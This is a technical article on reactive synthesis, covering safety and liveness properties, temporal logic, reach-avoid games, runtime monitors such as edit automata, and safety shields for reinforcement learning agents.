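# Reach-avoid and temporal-logic synthesis: guaranteeing both safety and progress

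## Safety, liveness and the games that decide whether both can be guaranteed

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a formal specification of what the controller must do. The controller may be a program, a circuit or the software that steers a robot. It runs indefinitely, responding to an environment it does not control. Much of the field concerns controllers that must never cause certain harms and must also complete a task.

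Safety or progress is often easy to achieve alone. A warehouse robot that never leaves its charging dock avoids collisions but makes no deliveries. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) notes that standing still forever is usually safe, and that reaching the goal is easier, at least in theory, for a robot that ignores its safety constraints. Whether one controller can guarantee both depends on where the robot starts, what actions it can take and how its surroundings may respond. Answering this exactly requires precise definitions of "never" and "eventually".

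### Two kinds of requirement

A behaviour, or run, is an infinite sequence of states, one for each step. If a system stops, the run by convention repeats the last state for ever. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property when every run it can produce is in the set.

Lamport (1977) introduced the division into safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, which deals with programs in which several processes run side by side. Ten years earlier, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program gives the right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so he had to generalise both properties. The first became safety, which means that something will not happen, and the second became liveness,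 which means that something must happen.

Lamport's first example is a buffer that holds a fixed number of messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out, and the safety property is that neither writes to a full buffer or reads from an empty one. The safety proof covers even runs in which the same process gets every turn. Lamport remarks that such runs do not affect safety, but a proof of liveness has to exclude them, because a reader that never gets a turn cannot read from an empty buffer but also makes no progress. Liveness guarantees often rest on a similar assumption that the environment will keep giving the controller chances to act, and stating that assumption correctly takes much of the effort.

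Rigorous definitions followed in the 1980s. Lamport gave one for safety in 1984. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the one for liveness, along with a slightly different version of safety. Write α for a finite sequence of states, β and σ for infinite ones, and σ[i] for the first i states of σ. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σ[i]β lies outside P for every β.
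- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ lies in P.

A safety violation happens at a definite point in a run, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Mutual exclusion, for example, is the safety property that two processes never execute their critical sections of code at the same time. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run. Termination and freedom from starvation are both liveness properties. Freedom from starvation means that a process makes progress infinitely often, so there is no single moment at which the good thing has happened. Alpern and Schneider deliberately allow for this. Only the set of all runs is both a safety property and a liveness property.

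The definitions matter to anyone judging a running system. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study what an observer can conclude from the finite beginning of a run. If the property is "the bad state never comes", the observer can refute it as soon as the bad state appears, but can never confirm it while the bad state remains possible. If the property is "a good state comes eventually", the observer can confirm it as soon as a good state appears, but can never refute it while a good state remains possible. If a good state must come infinitely often, and the system could always go on to satisfy or violate that requirement, no finite observation can confirm or refute it.

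Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is the requirement that an event of type B eventually happens and that every event before it is of type A. Alpern and Schneider split it into a safety property (nothing other than A happens before B) and a liveness property (B eventually happens). They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

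Given P, let S be the set of runs whose finite beginnings can all be continued to some run in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with every run outside S, so that the runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α lies in P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation of α falls outside S and is therefore in L.

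*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) illustrates this with a machine that does action 0 some finite number of times and then action 1 forever. Over infinite runs, S contains these runs and also the run that does 0 forever, since no finite stretch of zeros rules out a later switch to 1. S therefore means "never a 0 after a 1". L excludes only the endless run of zeros, so it means "a 1 comes at some point". Like the parked robot, the endless run of zeros satisfies the safety half but not the liveness half.

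Alpern and Schneider proved the theorem using topology, with safety properties as the closed sets and liveness properties as the dense ones. Amjad and colleagues re-proved it from their account of finite beginnings and checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The theorem does not guarantee that two liveness properties can be satisfied together. For example, "from some point on, only state x" and "from some point on, only state y" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. The theorem is also about sets of runs, whereas a controller has to choose moves, and a move that helps satisfy one half of a requirement may make the other half impossible to satisfy.

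### Writing requirements down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for such requirements. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977. To plain facts about the current state, and the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic, LTL adds operators that look along the run:

- X p, "next p", holds if p is true one step from now. "X docked": the robot is in its dock at the next step.
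- F p, "eventually p", holds if p is true now or at some later step. "F delivered": the parcel arrives sooner or later.
- G p, "always p", holds if p is true now and at every later step. "G not collision": the robot never hits anything.
- p U q, "p until q", holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. "Closed U paid": the gate stays closed until somebody pays, and somebody does pay.

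Next and until are enough to define the other operators. F p is "true U p", and G p is "not F not p". The operators also nest. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and G (request → F grant) means that every request is eventually granted. The reach-avoid requirement, to reach a target set without entering a hazard set on the way, is (not hazard) U target.

Every LTL formula describes an omega-regular property, meaning one that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can recognise. These automata can also recognise some properties that LTL cannot express.

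### The controller against the environment

In 1957, Alonzo Church posed the general problem of constructing a program that meets a given specification, or establishing that no such program exists. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) distinguishes realizability, the question of whether such a program exists, from synthesis, the task of constructing it. The specification usually consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must keep if those assumptions hold.

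The standard treatment turns the problem into a game on a graph. Each state belongs to either the controller or the environment, and the owner of the current state picks the next edge, producing an infinite run. The controller wins if the run satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins. Treating the environment as an opponent covers everything it might do, even if it isn't hostile. Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, note that such games first appeared in the study of automata and logic and only later became important for verifying and synthesizing programs.

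A strategy fixes a move for every finite history that ends in one of the player's states. It wins from a state if every run that follows it from there satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy. A specification is realizable if the controller can win from the start of the game.

Büchi and Landweber answered Church's question for omega-regular specifications in 1969. *Formats of Winning Strategies for Six Types of Pushdown Games* (2010) states their theorem this way: one of the two players always has a winning strategy that a finite-state machine can carry out, and an algorithm can find both the winner and the machine. So if a specification is unrealizable, the algorithm can prove it by producing a counter-strategy with which the environment defeats every controller.

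In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) describe an arbiter that controls two processes' access to a shared resource. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it must give no grant while an outside signal marks the resource as unavailable. These conditions are consistent, since some runs satisfy both, but they are unrealizable together. The environment can send one request and then keep the resource unavailable forever, so the arbiter must break one of them.

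Either condition can be met alone, since an arbiter that never grants anything keeps the safety rule and one that grants all the time serves every request. Kress-Gazit and Torfah make the two realizable together by assuming that the resource becomes available infinitely often. An arbiter that sees the availability signal before it answers can then hold each request until the resource is next available. This assumption plays the same role as the exclusion of one-sided schedules in Lamport's liveness proofs.

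### When chance decides

A worst-case opponent is too pessimistic a model for a slippery floor or a noisy motor, so a Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the opponent with chance. The agent chooses an action, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action. The agent's strategy in an MDP is usually called a policy.

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy through trial and error. It receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximize the total, usually with later rewards counting for less. Some reinforcement learning methods need no model of how the states change, which is a great advantage for complicated machines. Hsu and colleagues rightly object that a sum of rewards is the wrong kind of objective for temporal requirements, because a large enough reward at the target can outweigh the penalty for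 a brief visit to the hazard, which a reach-avoid requirement forbids. They instead use a value function built from minima and maxima over time. Another approach is to add a shield, a component that checks each action the agent proposes and overrides the ones that would break the specification.

When outcomes are random, "guarantee" can mean several things. A policy satisfies a requirement surely if every possible run satisfies it, almost surely if the runs that satisfy it have total probability one, and with probability at least p if they have total probability at least p, for some stated p below one. Suppose that an action leads to the target with probability one half and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that keeps trying will reach the target almost surely but not surely, because the run in which every attempt fails is possible, although it has probability zero. If a failed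 attempt instead led to an inescapable hazard, the agent would reach the target with probability at most one half.

For safety objectives in an MDP, sure and almost-sure winning coincide. A safety violation occurs after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of steps that can occur has positive probability, so a policy that risks a violation is not almost-surely safe. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) records this result and adds a third notion, limit-sure winning. The agent wins limit-surely if, for every ε > 0, it has a policy that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. For safety, this is also equivalent to the other two. For reaching a target, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide, but sure winning is harder.

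They differ once agents have to act as a team against an opponent. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots try to get through a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. The team wins if a robot crosses alone and unscanned. If the guard scans a robot crossing alone, the team can try again. If both robots cross at once, they break in the narrow doorway and the team loses.

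With a shared coin the robots could take turns at random and would succeed almost surely. Without one, let each robot cross with a small probability ε in each round. Whichever robot the guard scans, the other gets through alone with probability ε(1−ε), both robots break with probability ε², and otherwise the round repeats. The chance of eventual success is therefore

ε(1−ε) / (ε(1−ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

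The robots can bring this probability as close to one as they like by crossing more rarely, but they cannot reach one, since ε = 0 means that both hide for ever, which is safe but makes no progress. Brice and colleagues show that deciding whether such a team can win limit-surely is NP-complete when the goal is to reach a target, so nobody expects an efficient general algorithm, but takes only polynomial time when the goal is safety.

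Requiring different strengths of guarantee for different conditions brings complications even for a single agent. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) contains an MDP in which the agent can satisfy one condition on every run while bringing the probability of another arbitrarily close to one, but not equal to one. A designer who wants safety on every run and progress almost surely has to solve for both conditions together.

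### Two fixed points and six states

The computations for games without chance on a finite graph are simple enough to do by hand. Let T be the set of targets and H the set of hazards, with no state in both. For any set of states X, let Pre(X) be the set of states from which the controller can force the next step into X. It contains the controller's states with at least one edge into X and the environment's states whose edges all lead into X.

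To find the reach-avoid set, start from the target. Add every non-hazard state from which the controller can force a step into the set, and repeat until nothing new comes in. The result is the least fixed point, the smallest set that solves

X = T ∪ (Pre(X) \ H).

On a finite graph this process must end, because each round except the last adds at least one state. Without hazards, the result is called the attractor of T, and *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) reports that computing it takes time proportional to the number of edges.

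The safe set, from which the controller can avoid the hazard for ever, comes from the opposite direction. Start with all non-hazard states and throw out every state from which the controller cannot force the next step to stay inside. Repeat until nothing more has to go. The result is the greatest fixed point, the largest set that solves

X = Pre(X) \ H.

*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) computes the same set by removing the environment's attractor to the hazard from the graph and keeping what remains.

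Now take a graph with six states in which the controller chooses every move. State a has edges to b and h. State b has only a loop to itself. State h, the hazard, has an edge to t. State t, a target, loops to itself. State c has an edge to u, which is also a target and has an edge to h.

The reach-avoid computation starts with t and u. It adds c, the only other non-hazard state with an edge into this set. The next round adds nothing, because the only edges out of a lead to b and h, so the reach-avoid set is {c, t, u}. The safe-set computation starts with a, b, c, t and u. It first removes u, whose only edge leads to the hazard, and then c, whose only edge leads to u. The remaining set, {a, b, t}, is stable.

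| State | Can reach a target, hazards ignored | Can avoid the hazard for ever | In the reach-avoid set | Can visit a target again and again without hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | no |
| b | no | yes | no | no |
| c | yes | no | yes | no |
| h (hazard) | yes | no | no | no |
| t (target) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| u (target) | yes | no | yes | no |

Solving the reachability and safety problems separately and intersecting the answers gives {a, t} here, which wrongly includes a and omits c. From a, the controller can reach a target through h or stay safe through b, but it cannot do both because the two plans need different first moves. From c, the controller can reach u without touching the hazard, which meets the reach-avoid requirement. The intersection omits c because the hazard is unavoidable after the controller reaches u.

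Hsu and colleagues give both reasons, in general form, why the reach-avoid set differs from the set intersection. They argue that the second is useful. A driver may want a rule that keeps a car out of a road junction only until it reaches a point where cross traffic can see it. Whether c is an acceptable place to start depends on whether the task ends on arrival.

If the task continues after the target is reached, the requirement has to be stronger. If the controller must reach a target again and again while always avoiding the hazard, only t remains. The computation nests one fixed point inside another. It keeps only those targets from which the controller can safely return to a target, recomputes which states can reach them, and repeats. Such recurrence conditions are central to GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes polynomial time, compared with doubly exponential time for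 full LTL, as Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*.

Who controls each state matters as much as the edges do. If the environment controls state a, then a is no longer in the safe set, because the environment can move to h. It is also no longer in the set that can reach a target, because the environment can move to b instead.

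The choice between the least and greatest fixed points matters because the reach-avoid equation also has a larger solution, {a, b, c, t, u}. State b qualifies because its successor, b itself, is in the set, and a qualifies because it can move to b, but neither can reach the target without passing through the hazard. The least fixed point excludes both because it contains only states with a finite chain of safe steps to the target. Alpern and Schneider observe the same contrast between proofs, where one proves safety with an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, and liveness with a well-founded argument, which relies on a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

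Knowing the winning region is enough to win a safety game, because any strategy that stays inside it wins. A reach-avoid controller must also get closer to the target, since if the graph lets it wait in place, it can stay in the winning region forever and never arrive.

A shield that preserves liveness blocks every move after which the agent could no longer be guaranteed to reach the goal. It still lets the agent wait forever, as Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge of their own shield. A shield that enforces liveness also makes the agent reach the goal.

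## A program monitor that can stop bad actions but cannot make good ones happen

Computer security had a version of the shield long before learning agents did. A program monitor intercepts the actions that an untrusted program attempts and responds before a forbidden one takes effect. Firewalls, virtual machines and operating systems all do this. Unlike a synthesized controller, a monitor does not choose the program's actions, and it usually has no information about what the program will attempt next.

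In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) give the example of a market where a program acts for a customer, who can browse, take n apples or pay for n apples. The policy requires every take(n) to have a matching pay(n), in either order. A monitor can easily stop the customer from taking apples, but it has much less influence over whether the customer pays.

### Monitors that only watch and halt

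In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if its only response to a violation is to terminate the program. The monitor observes a single run, step by step. By definition it does not analyse the program's code, so it cannot predict the next steps or determine what the program would have done in other circumstances.

Suppose that a finite run violates the policy but some continuation of it would satisfy the policy. The program might stop after that finite run, so the monitor must halt it earlier, which also prevents the acceptable continuation. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a policy exactly only if every continuation of a bad finite run is also bad. The monitor must also reject each bad run after finitely many steps, because it can never inspect a complete infinite run. Schneider showed that any policy meeting these conditions is a safety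 property.

A monitor never has grounds to halt a program for violating a liveness property, because any finite run can still go on to satisfy it. Halting would also prevent the program from ever doing what the property requires. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can obey by doing nothing and keeping the money. "Payment guarantees service" is not a safety property, so no halting monitor can enforce it.

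A monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. One example is a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. The deadline makes this a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor terminates the program. If the limit is in program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the program also stops the count.

### What counts as enforcement

A monitor that terminates every program before its first action will never let a bad action through. To rule out such monitors, Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy. If this were the only requirement, a monitor could enforce any property by outputting the same harmless sequence every time. A monitor is transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the policy, by outputting either the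 same run or one that counts as equivalent in that system.

Ligatti and colleagues model halting monitors as truncation automata, which either let an action through or halt the program. A later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), shows that when these automata must reproduce valid runs unchanged, they can enforce a property exactly when it is a safety property, the empty run satisfies it, and an algorithm can check it on every finite run.

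The market policy fails the first of these tests. A program that attempts take(5) violates the policy if it then stops, but satisfies it if it goes on to pay(5). A truncation automaton therefore has no correct response to take(5). If the automaton allows the action, the program may stop without paying, so the monitor is unsound. If it halts the program, it may cut off a run that would have become valid, so the monitor is not transparent.

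### Holding back the apples

An edit automaton is more powerful, because it can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions of its own. In the market, it suppresses take(5) but keeps a record of it. If the next action is pay(5), it outputs both. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts the transaction. When the customer pays first, the monitor holds back the payment, lets any browsing through, and outputs the complete transaction when the customer takes the apples.

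| The program attempts | The monitor outputs |
|---|---|
| take(5), pay(5) | take(5), pay(5) |
| pay(5), browse, take(5) | browse, take(5), pay(5) |
| take(5), browse | a warning, and no apples change hands |
| take(5), then stops | nothing |

This monitor never outputs an unpaid take and never blocks a properly paid one. But it is transparent only if the designer reads the policy as forbidding "take, browse, pay", even though the customer eventually pays. The designer also has to treat an early payment as equivalent to the same payment made after some browsing.

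The monitor must be able to both insert and suppress actions. If it could only insert them, it would have no correct response to a customer who pays first. Letting the payment through is wrong if the customer never takes the apples, halting is wrong if take(5) comes next, and inserting take(5) is wrong if the customer is about to take the apples anyway. If it could only suppress actions, it would fail when take(5) comes first, because the customer might never pay if it lets the action through, and suppressing the action would leave a later payment with no apples to match.

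Even with both powers, the monitor does not make anyone pay. If no payment comes, the apples stay in the shop, and the policy holds because there is no debt. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar limit for monitors that only suppress actions. In one example, a server must answer each request before accepting another. The monitor can suppress further requests until the server answers, but the server still has to produce the answer.

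Ligatti and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which the monitor must output each action of a valid run before it handles the next. They prove that if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, a monitor under this rule can enforce only safety properties, whatever edits it can make. The monitor has to alter every invalid run, but if it alters the beginning of a run that later becomes valid, it can no longer output that run action for action. An edit automaton can enforce more only because it may delay the program's actions or output a run that is equivalent, but not identical, to the valid one.

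### Infinite renewal

If every run is finite, an edit automaton can enforce any property that an algorithm can check and the empty run satisfies. It holds back actions until the run so far is valid, releases them, and does the same with the next actions. If the whole run is invalid, it outputs only the longest valid beginning.

A web server or an operating system may run indefinitely, and then this method sometimes fails. Ligatti and colleagues call the properties for which it works infinite renewal properties. Let P be a set of runs, including finite ones, since a program may stop. As before, σ[i] is the beginning of σ of length i, counted here in actions. P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite run σ,

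σ is in P if and only if σ[i] is in P for infinitely many i.

The buffering argument follows from this definition. A valid infinite run has infinitely many valid beginnings, so the monitor keeps emptying its buffer and eventually outputs every action. An invalid infinite run has a last valid beginning. The monitor outputs the actions up to that point and holds back the rest, so its output is a valid finite run.

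Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. One example is the policy that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The only valid beginnings are the empty one and those that include an audit, so the monitor holds back all of the program's actions until the audit arrives. If it never does, the monitor never outputs anything, which satisfies the policy but looks from outside the same as a program that never started.

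The policy that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is a liveness property outside the class. Suppose a program opens resources 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, closes 3, and so on. The infinite run is valid because the program eventually closes every resource. But at least one resource is open after every action, so no nonempty beginning of the run is valid. A monitor that waits for a valid beginning would hold back the whole run, although transparency requires it to output every action. If it released anything earlier, the program might stop with a resource still open. "Every request is eventually granted" raises the same difficulty when requests overlap. With only one resource, this problem does not arise, because each opening and closing forms a complete transaction.

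A monitor can enforce slightly more than the infinite renewal properties. If only one valid continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can stop reading the program's actions and output the rest itself. Ligatti and colleagues regard this as a corner case that adds little, which seems right because few useful policies leave a program only one way to continue.

### Memory and control over actions

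Edit automata may have infinitely many states, but real monitors have finite memory. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, report a result of Beauquier and colleagues on what finite-state edit automata can enforce. Each property is described by a finite automaton that reads the program's actions and is in a final state whenever the run so far is valid. The largest class of these properties that finite-state edit automata can enforce consists of those whose automaton has a final state on every cycle. If a cycle had no final state, the program could repeat it any number of times before the run became valid. The monitor would have to store all those actions to release them later, and it would eventually run out of memory.

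This excludes some simple policies. Ligatti and colleagues discuss a log-in policy in which a user may obtain credentials any number of times and must then log in. It is an infinite renewal property, but the credential requests form a cycle with no final state. A cap on the number of requests would remove the cycle. The market monitor has infinitely many states for a different reason. It must store n, so a cap on the size of a purchase makes it finite. It does not have to store the browsing that follows an early payment, because it lets those actions through immediately.

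The other conditions concern what the monitor can do with an action. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, divide actions into four kinds:

- Controllable actions, such as opening a file, which the monitor can both block and insert.
- Insertable actions, such as an added delay before the program handles a request, which the monitor can add but not remove.
- Suppressible actions, such as sending an email, which it can block but not produce.
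- Observable actions, which it can only watch.

A monitor can buffer only controllable actions, because it must first withhold each action and later produce it. Khoury and Hallé therefore treat infinite renewal as an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. If the monitor can only suppress or observe each action, buffering does not let it enforce any more properties.

Ligatti and colleagues had already noted the problem. Suppose a program sends an email, waits for the reply and then misuses it. The monitor cannot delay the email until it has checked how the program uses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. A monitor may also be unable to supply a missing action, for instance because it lacks a secret key. In the market, it could insert pay(5) only if it had access to the customer's money.

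### Why the method fails for a robot

Most robot actions are like sending the email. Consider a delivery robot that must deliver every parcel it picks up. As in the market example, a monitor would hold back "pick up" until the program attempted "deliver". But the gripper would then be empty, and the program, reading its sensors, would never attempt a delivery. To keep the program going, the monitor would have to supply false sensor readings for an entire journey that had not taken place, which it could do only by simulating the robot's surroundings.

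Releasing the stored commands later would not work either. The program chose them for the positions of people and obstacles at the time, and those positions have since changed. The monitor cannot prevent this, just as it cannot stop the clock in Schneider's example. Ligatti and colleagues likewise note that time-dependent actions in software may have a different effect if the monitor delays them. Withholding a command can also do harm, since a moving robot keeps rolling if the monitor holds back the command to brake.

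Inserting commands is more practical. Lanotte and colleagues build monitors for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and other industrial equipment. Their monitor runs on separate hardware, suppresses incorrect commands from a controller that malware has taken over, and issues correct commands when the controller fails to. They tested the design on a simulated water-treatment plant with five kinds of malware. The monitor enforces properties of signals, messages and commands, so it can ensure that the command to open a valve is sent, but whether the tank then drains depends on the plant. Similarly, a monitor can command a robot to turn its wheels, but whether the robot reaches its destination also depends on what is in its way.

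The monitor has no information about what can happen next. *Edit Automata* gives a software example in which such information lets a monitor enforce more policies. The policy is that a program must have closed all its resources when it exits, which is not a safety property. If a tool has already inserted the necessary closing actions at every exit of every program, even a truncation automaton can enforce this policy. It can safely let a program open a resource because a closing action will follow.

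A robot's monitor needs the same kind of knowledge about its surroundings, such as how fast people can move or whether a closed door will open again. If the door may stay shut forever, no sequence of motor commands can guarantee that the robot gets through. If the door always reopens eventually in the model, the monitor can treat the task as a game against whatever else the model allows to happen, and choose commands that win it. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use such games to shield learned policies in *Follow the STARs*.

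## A safety shield on a learning agent, and why the agent can still stall

A monitor with a model of what can happen next can step in long before any harm occurs. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge, while its behaviour is still normal. This example comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the paper that brought shields to learning agents. Bloem and others had proposed shields for reactive systems in general in 2015. Learning agents particularly need them because they find out which actions are harmful by trying them.

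### Building the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to use as little energy as possible, without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

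The construction starts from two finite automata. The first is an abstract model of the environment, which at each step reads the agent's action and a label that coarsely describes the current state. It must accept every sequence the real system can produce, and it may accept others. It can omit anything that doesn't affect safety, which here means the heater. The second is the safety automaton, which reads the same sequence and enters an error state as soon as the sequence violates the specification. For the tank, it must track how long the valve has been in its current setting.

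The two automata form a safety game in which each state pairs one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks a label, the agent picks an action, and both automata take a step. The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state. If the environment does something the abstract model rules out, the agent wins by convention, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The game for the tank has 602 states.

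The greatest fixed point described earlier gives the winning region W of this game. Let g be the current state of the game, l the current label and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows if the agent takes action a. The shield then allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

For the tank, this rule forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none flow out. Opening it at 93 could therefore raise the level to 99, but opening it at 94 could raise it to 100, which is forbidden. When the water runs low, the shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because a valve that is closed must then stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres may drain away.

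From any state in W, at least one action leads to a state in W whatever label comes next, so the shield always leaves the agent an allowed action. It blocks an action only if some environment response allowed by the abstract model would then force a violation. If the model is coarse, the shield can still block actions that are harmless in reality.

Sometimes a very coarse model is enough. In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block, and the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) review the method and warn that a shield does not protect against a dangerous state that the model marks as harmless.

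### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the allowed actions, and the agent picks one. A post-shield checks the action the agent has picked and, if W rules it out, substitutes an allowed one. The post-shield has to do this immediately, whereas an edit automaton can hold an action back for later.

Pre-shielding leaves the final choice with the agent, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as input, which versions of several common algorithms can do. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, even one that has finished learning. But when the shield replaces an action, the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first allowed one. The agent can then either receive a penalty for the blocked actions or credit them with the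 reward the substitute earned.

In one test on a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The robot received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for each violation, and only unshielded robots ever had a negative total. The shielded robot reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot with large penalties never did, so raising the penalty did not replace the shield. In a second test, on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path in that test.

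The robot completed its tour because the tour earned a reward. Nothing in the shield's specification required it to visit any region.

The shield also has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one. This happened even when agents received a penalty for blocked actions.

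### Safety has a most permissive shield

A shield may allow several actions at a given step, so it amounts to a strategy that leaves some choices open. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) calls such a strategy maximally permissive if it includes every winning strategy. If the controller can win a safety game, a maximally permissive strategy always exists, and it allows exactly the moves that stay in W.

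This strategy wins, like any strategy that stays inside W, because W contains no hazard, the controller always has a move that stays in W, and no move by the environment leaves W.

It also includes every winning strategy. Suppose a winning strategy, after some history, moves to a state v outside W. From then on the strategy avoids the hazard whatever the environment does, so the controller could win from v by playing the same way. Then v would belong to W, a contradiction.

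According to classical results listed in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), this strategy is unique and needs no memory. The blocked moves are the controller's edges that leave W, and *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives an algorithm that finds them in time proportional to the number of edges.

### Progress has none

In a game with two states, the agent can wait in the first state, which leaves it there, or go, which takes it to the goal. The specification requires the agent to eventually reach the goal.

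The agent can wait any finite number of times and then go, but it must not wait for ever. A maximally permissive strategy would have to include "wait n times, then go" for every n, so it would have to allow another wait after any number of waits. It would then also allow the agent to wait for ever, so it would not be winning. Any winning strategy must forbid waiting after some number of waits, and another winning strategy allows one more wait.

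This is why a shield that only preserves liveness lets the agent stall. The agent can still go after each wait, so the shield allows every wait.

More memory would not make a shield maximally permissive. A shield excludes a run by blocking a move in it, so the runs it allows form a safety property. If a shield allows every run of the form "wait n times, then go", it also allows the endless wait, just as the safety half of the earlier 0-then-1 machine contains the endless run of zeros.

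Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, studied the question for parity games, whose winning conditions can express every omega-regular requirement. They showed that some of these games have no winning strategy that contains the behaviours of all the others. However, a winning strategy that contains the behaviours of all memoryless winning strategies always exists, and their algorithm finds it by turning the parity game into a safety game. This result is little help to an agent with good reason to wait in the two-state game, because the only memoryless winning strategy there is to go at once.

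A shield that only keeps the goal reachable can be enough for some agents to reach it. Koenighofer and colleagues mention ε-greedy agents, which take a random action with probability ε at each step. In the two-state game, such an agent goes with probability at least ε/2 at each step, so the chance that it is still waiting after n steps is at most (1 − ε/2)ⁿ. This tends to zero, so the agent reaches the goal almost surely. The argument no longer applies once the agent stops exploring, as it may well do after training.

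Without an assumption of this kind, the shield has to force the agent to go at some point. Koenighofer and colleagues identify timing as the main problem, because any intervention may come too early, when the agent might have gone by itself a little later. One approach they describe assigns separate penalties to violations and interventions and weighs them against each other.

### Deadlines

"Reach the goal within k steps" is a safety property, because any run that violates it has done so by step k. The designer adds a step counter to the game, counting down from k, and treats it as a hazard if the counter reaches zero before the agent reaches the goal. The ordinary shield construction then produces a shield that enforces arrival by the deadline.

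Its winning region comes from the reach-avoid computation. With c steps left, the agent can still meet the deadline if and only if it is in a target state or a state that the computation adds in its first c rounds. In the two-state game with k = 3, the shield allows two waits and then only "go". A larger k allows more waiting, and k can be arbitrarily large.

The counter multiplies the number of states by up to k + 1, so a deadline of 100 steps would increase a game the size of the water tank's from 602 states to about 60,000. Occasionally the environment already includes a counter, such as the oxygen level in the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. Alshiekh and colleagues used a shield to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent never violated this rule and scored as well as without the shield.

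If the deadline k is too small, the shield rules out states from which the agent could still reach the goal after the deadline. When the goal is seven steps away and the deadline is six, the shield allows no action, even if there are no obstacles. In a finite game against a worst-case environment, setting k to the number of states avoids this, because the reach-avoid computation finishes within that many rounds.

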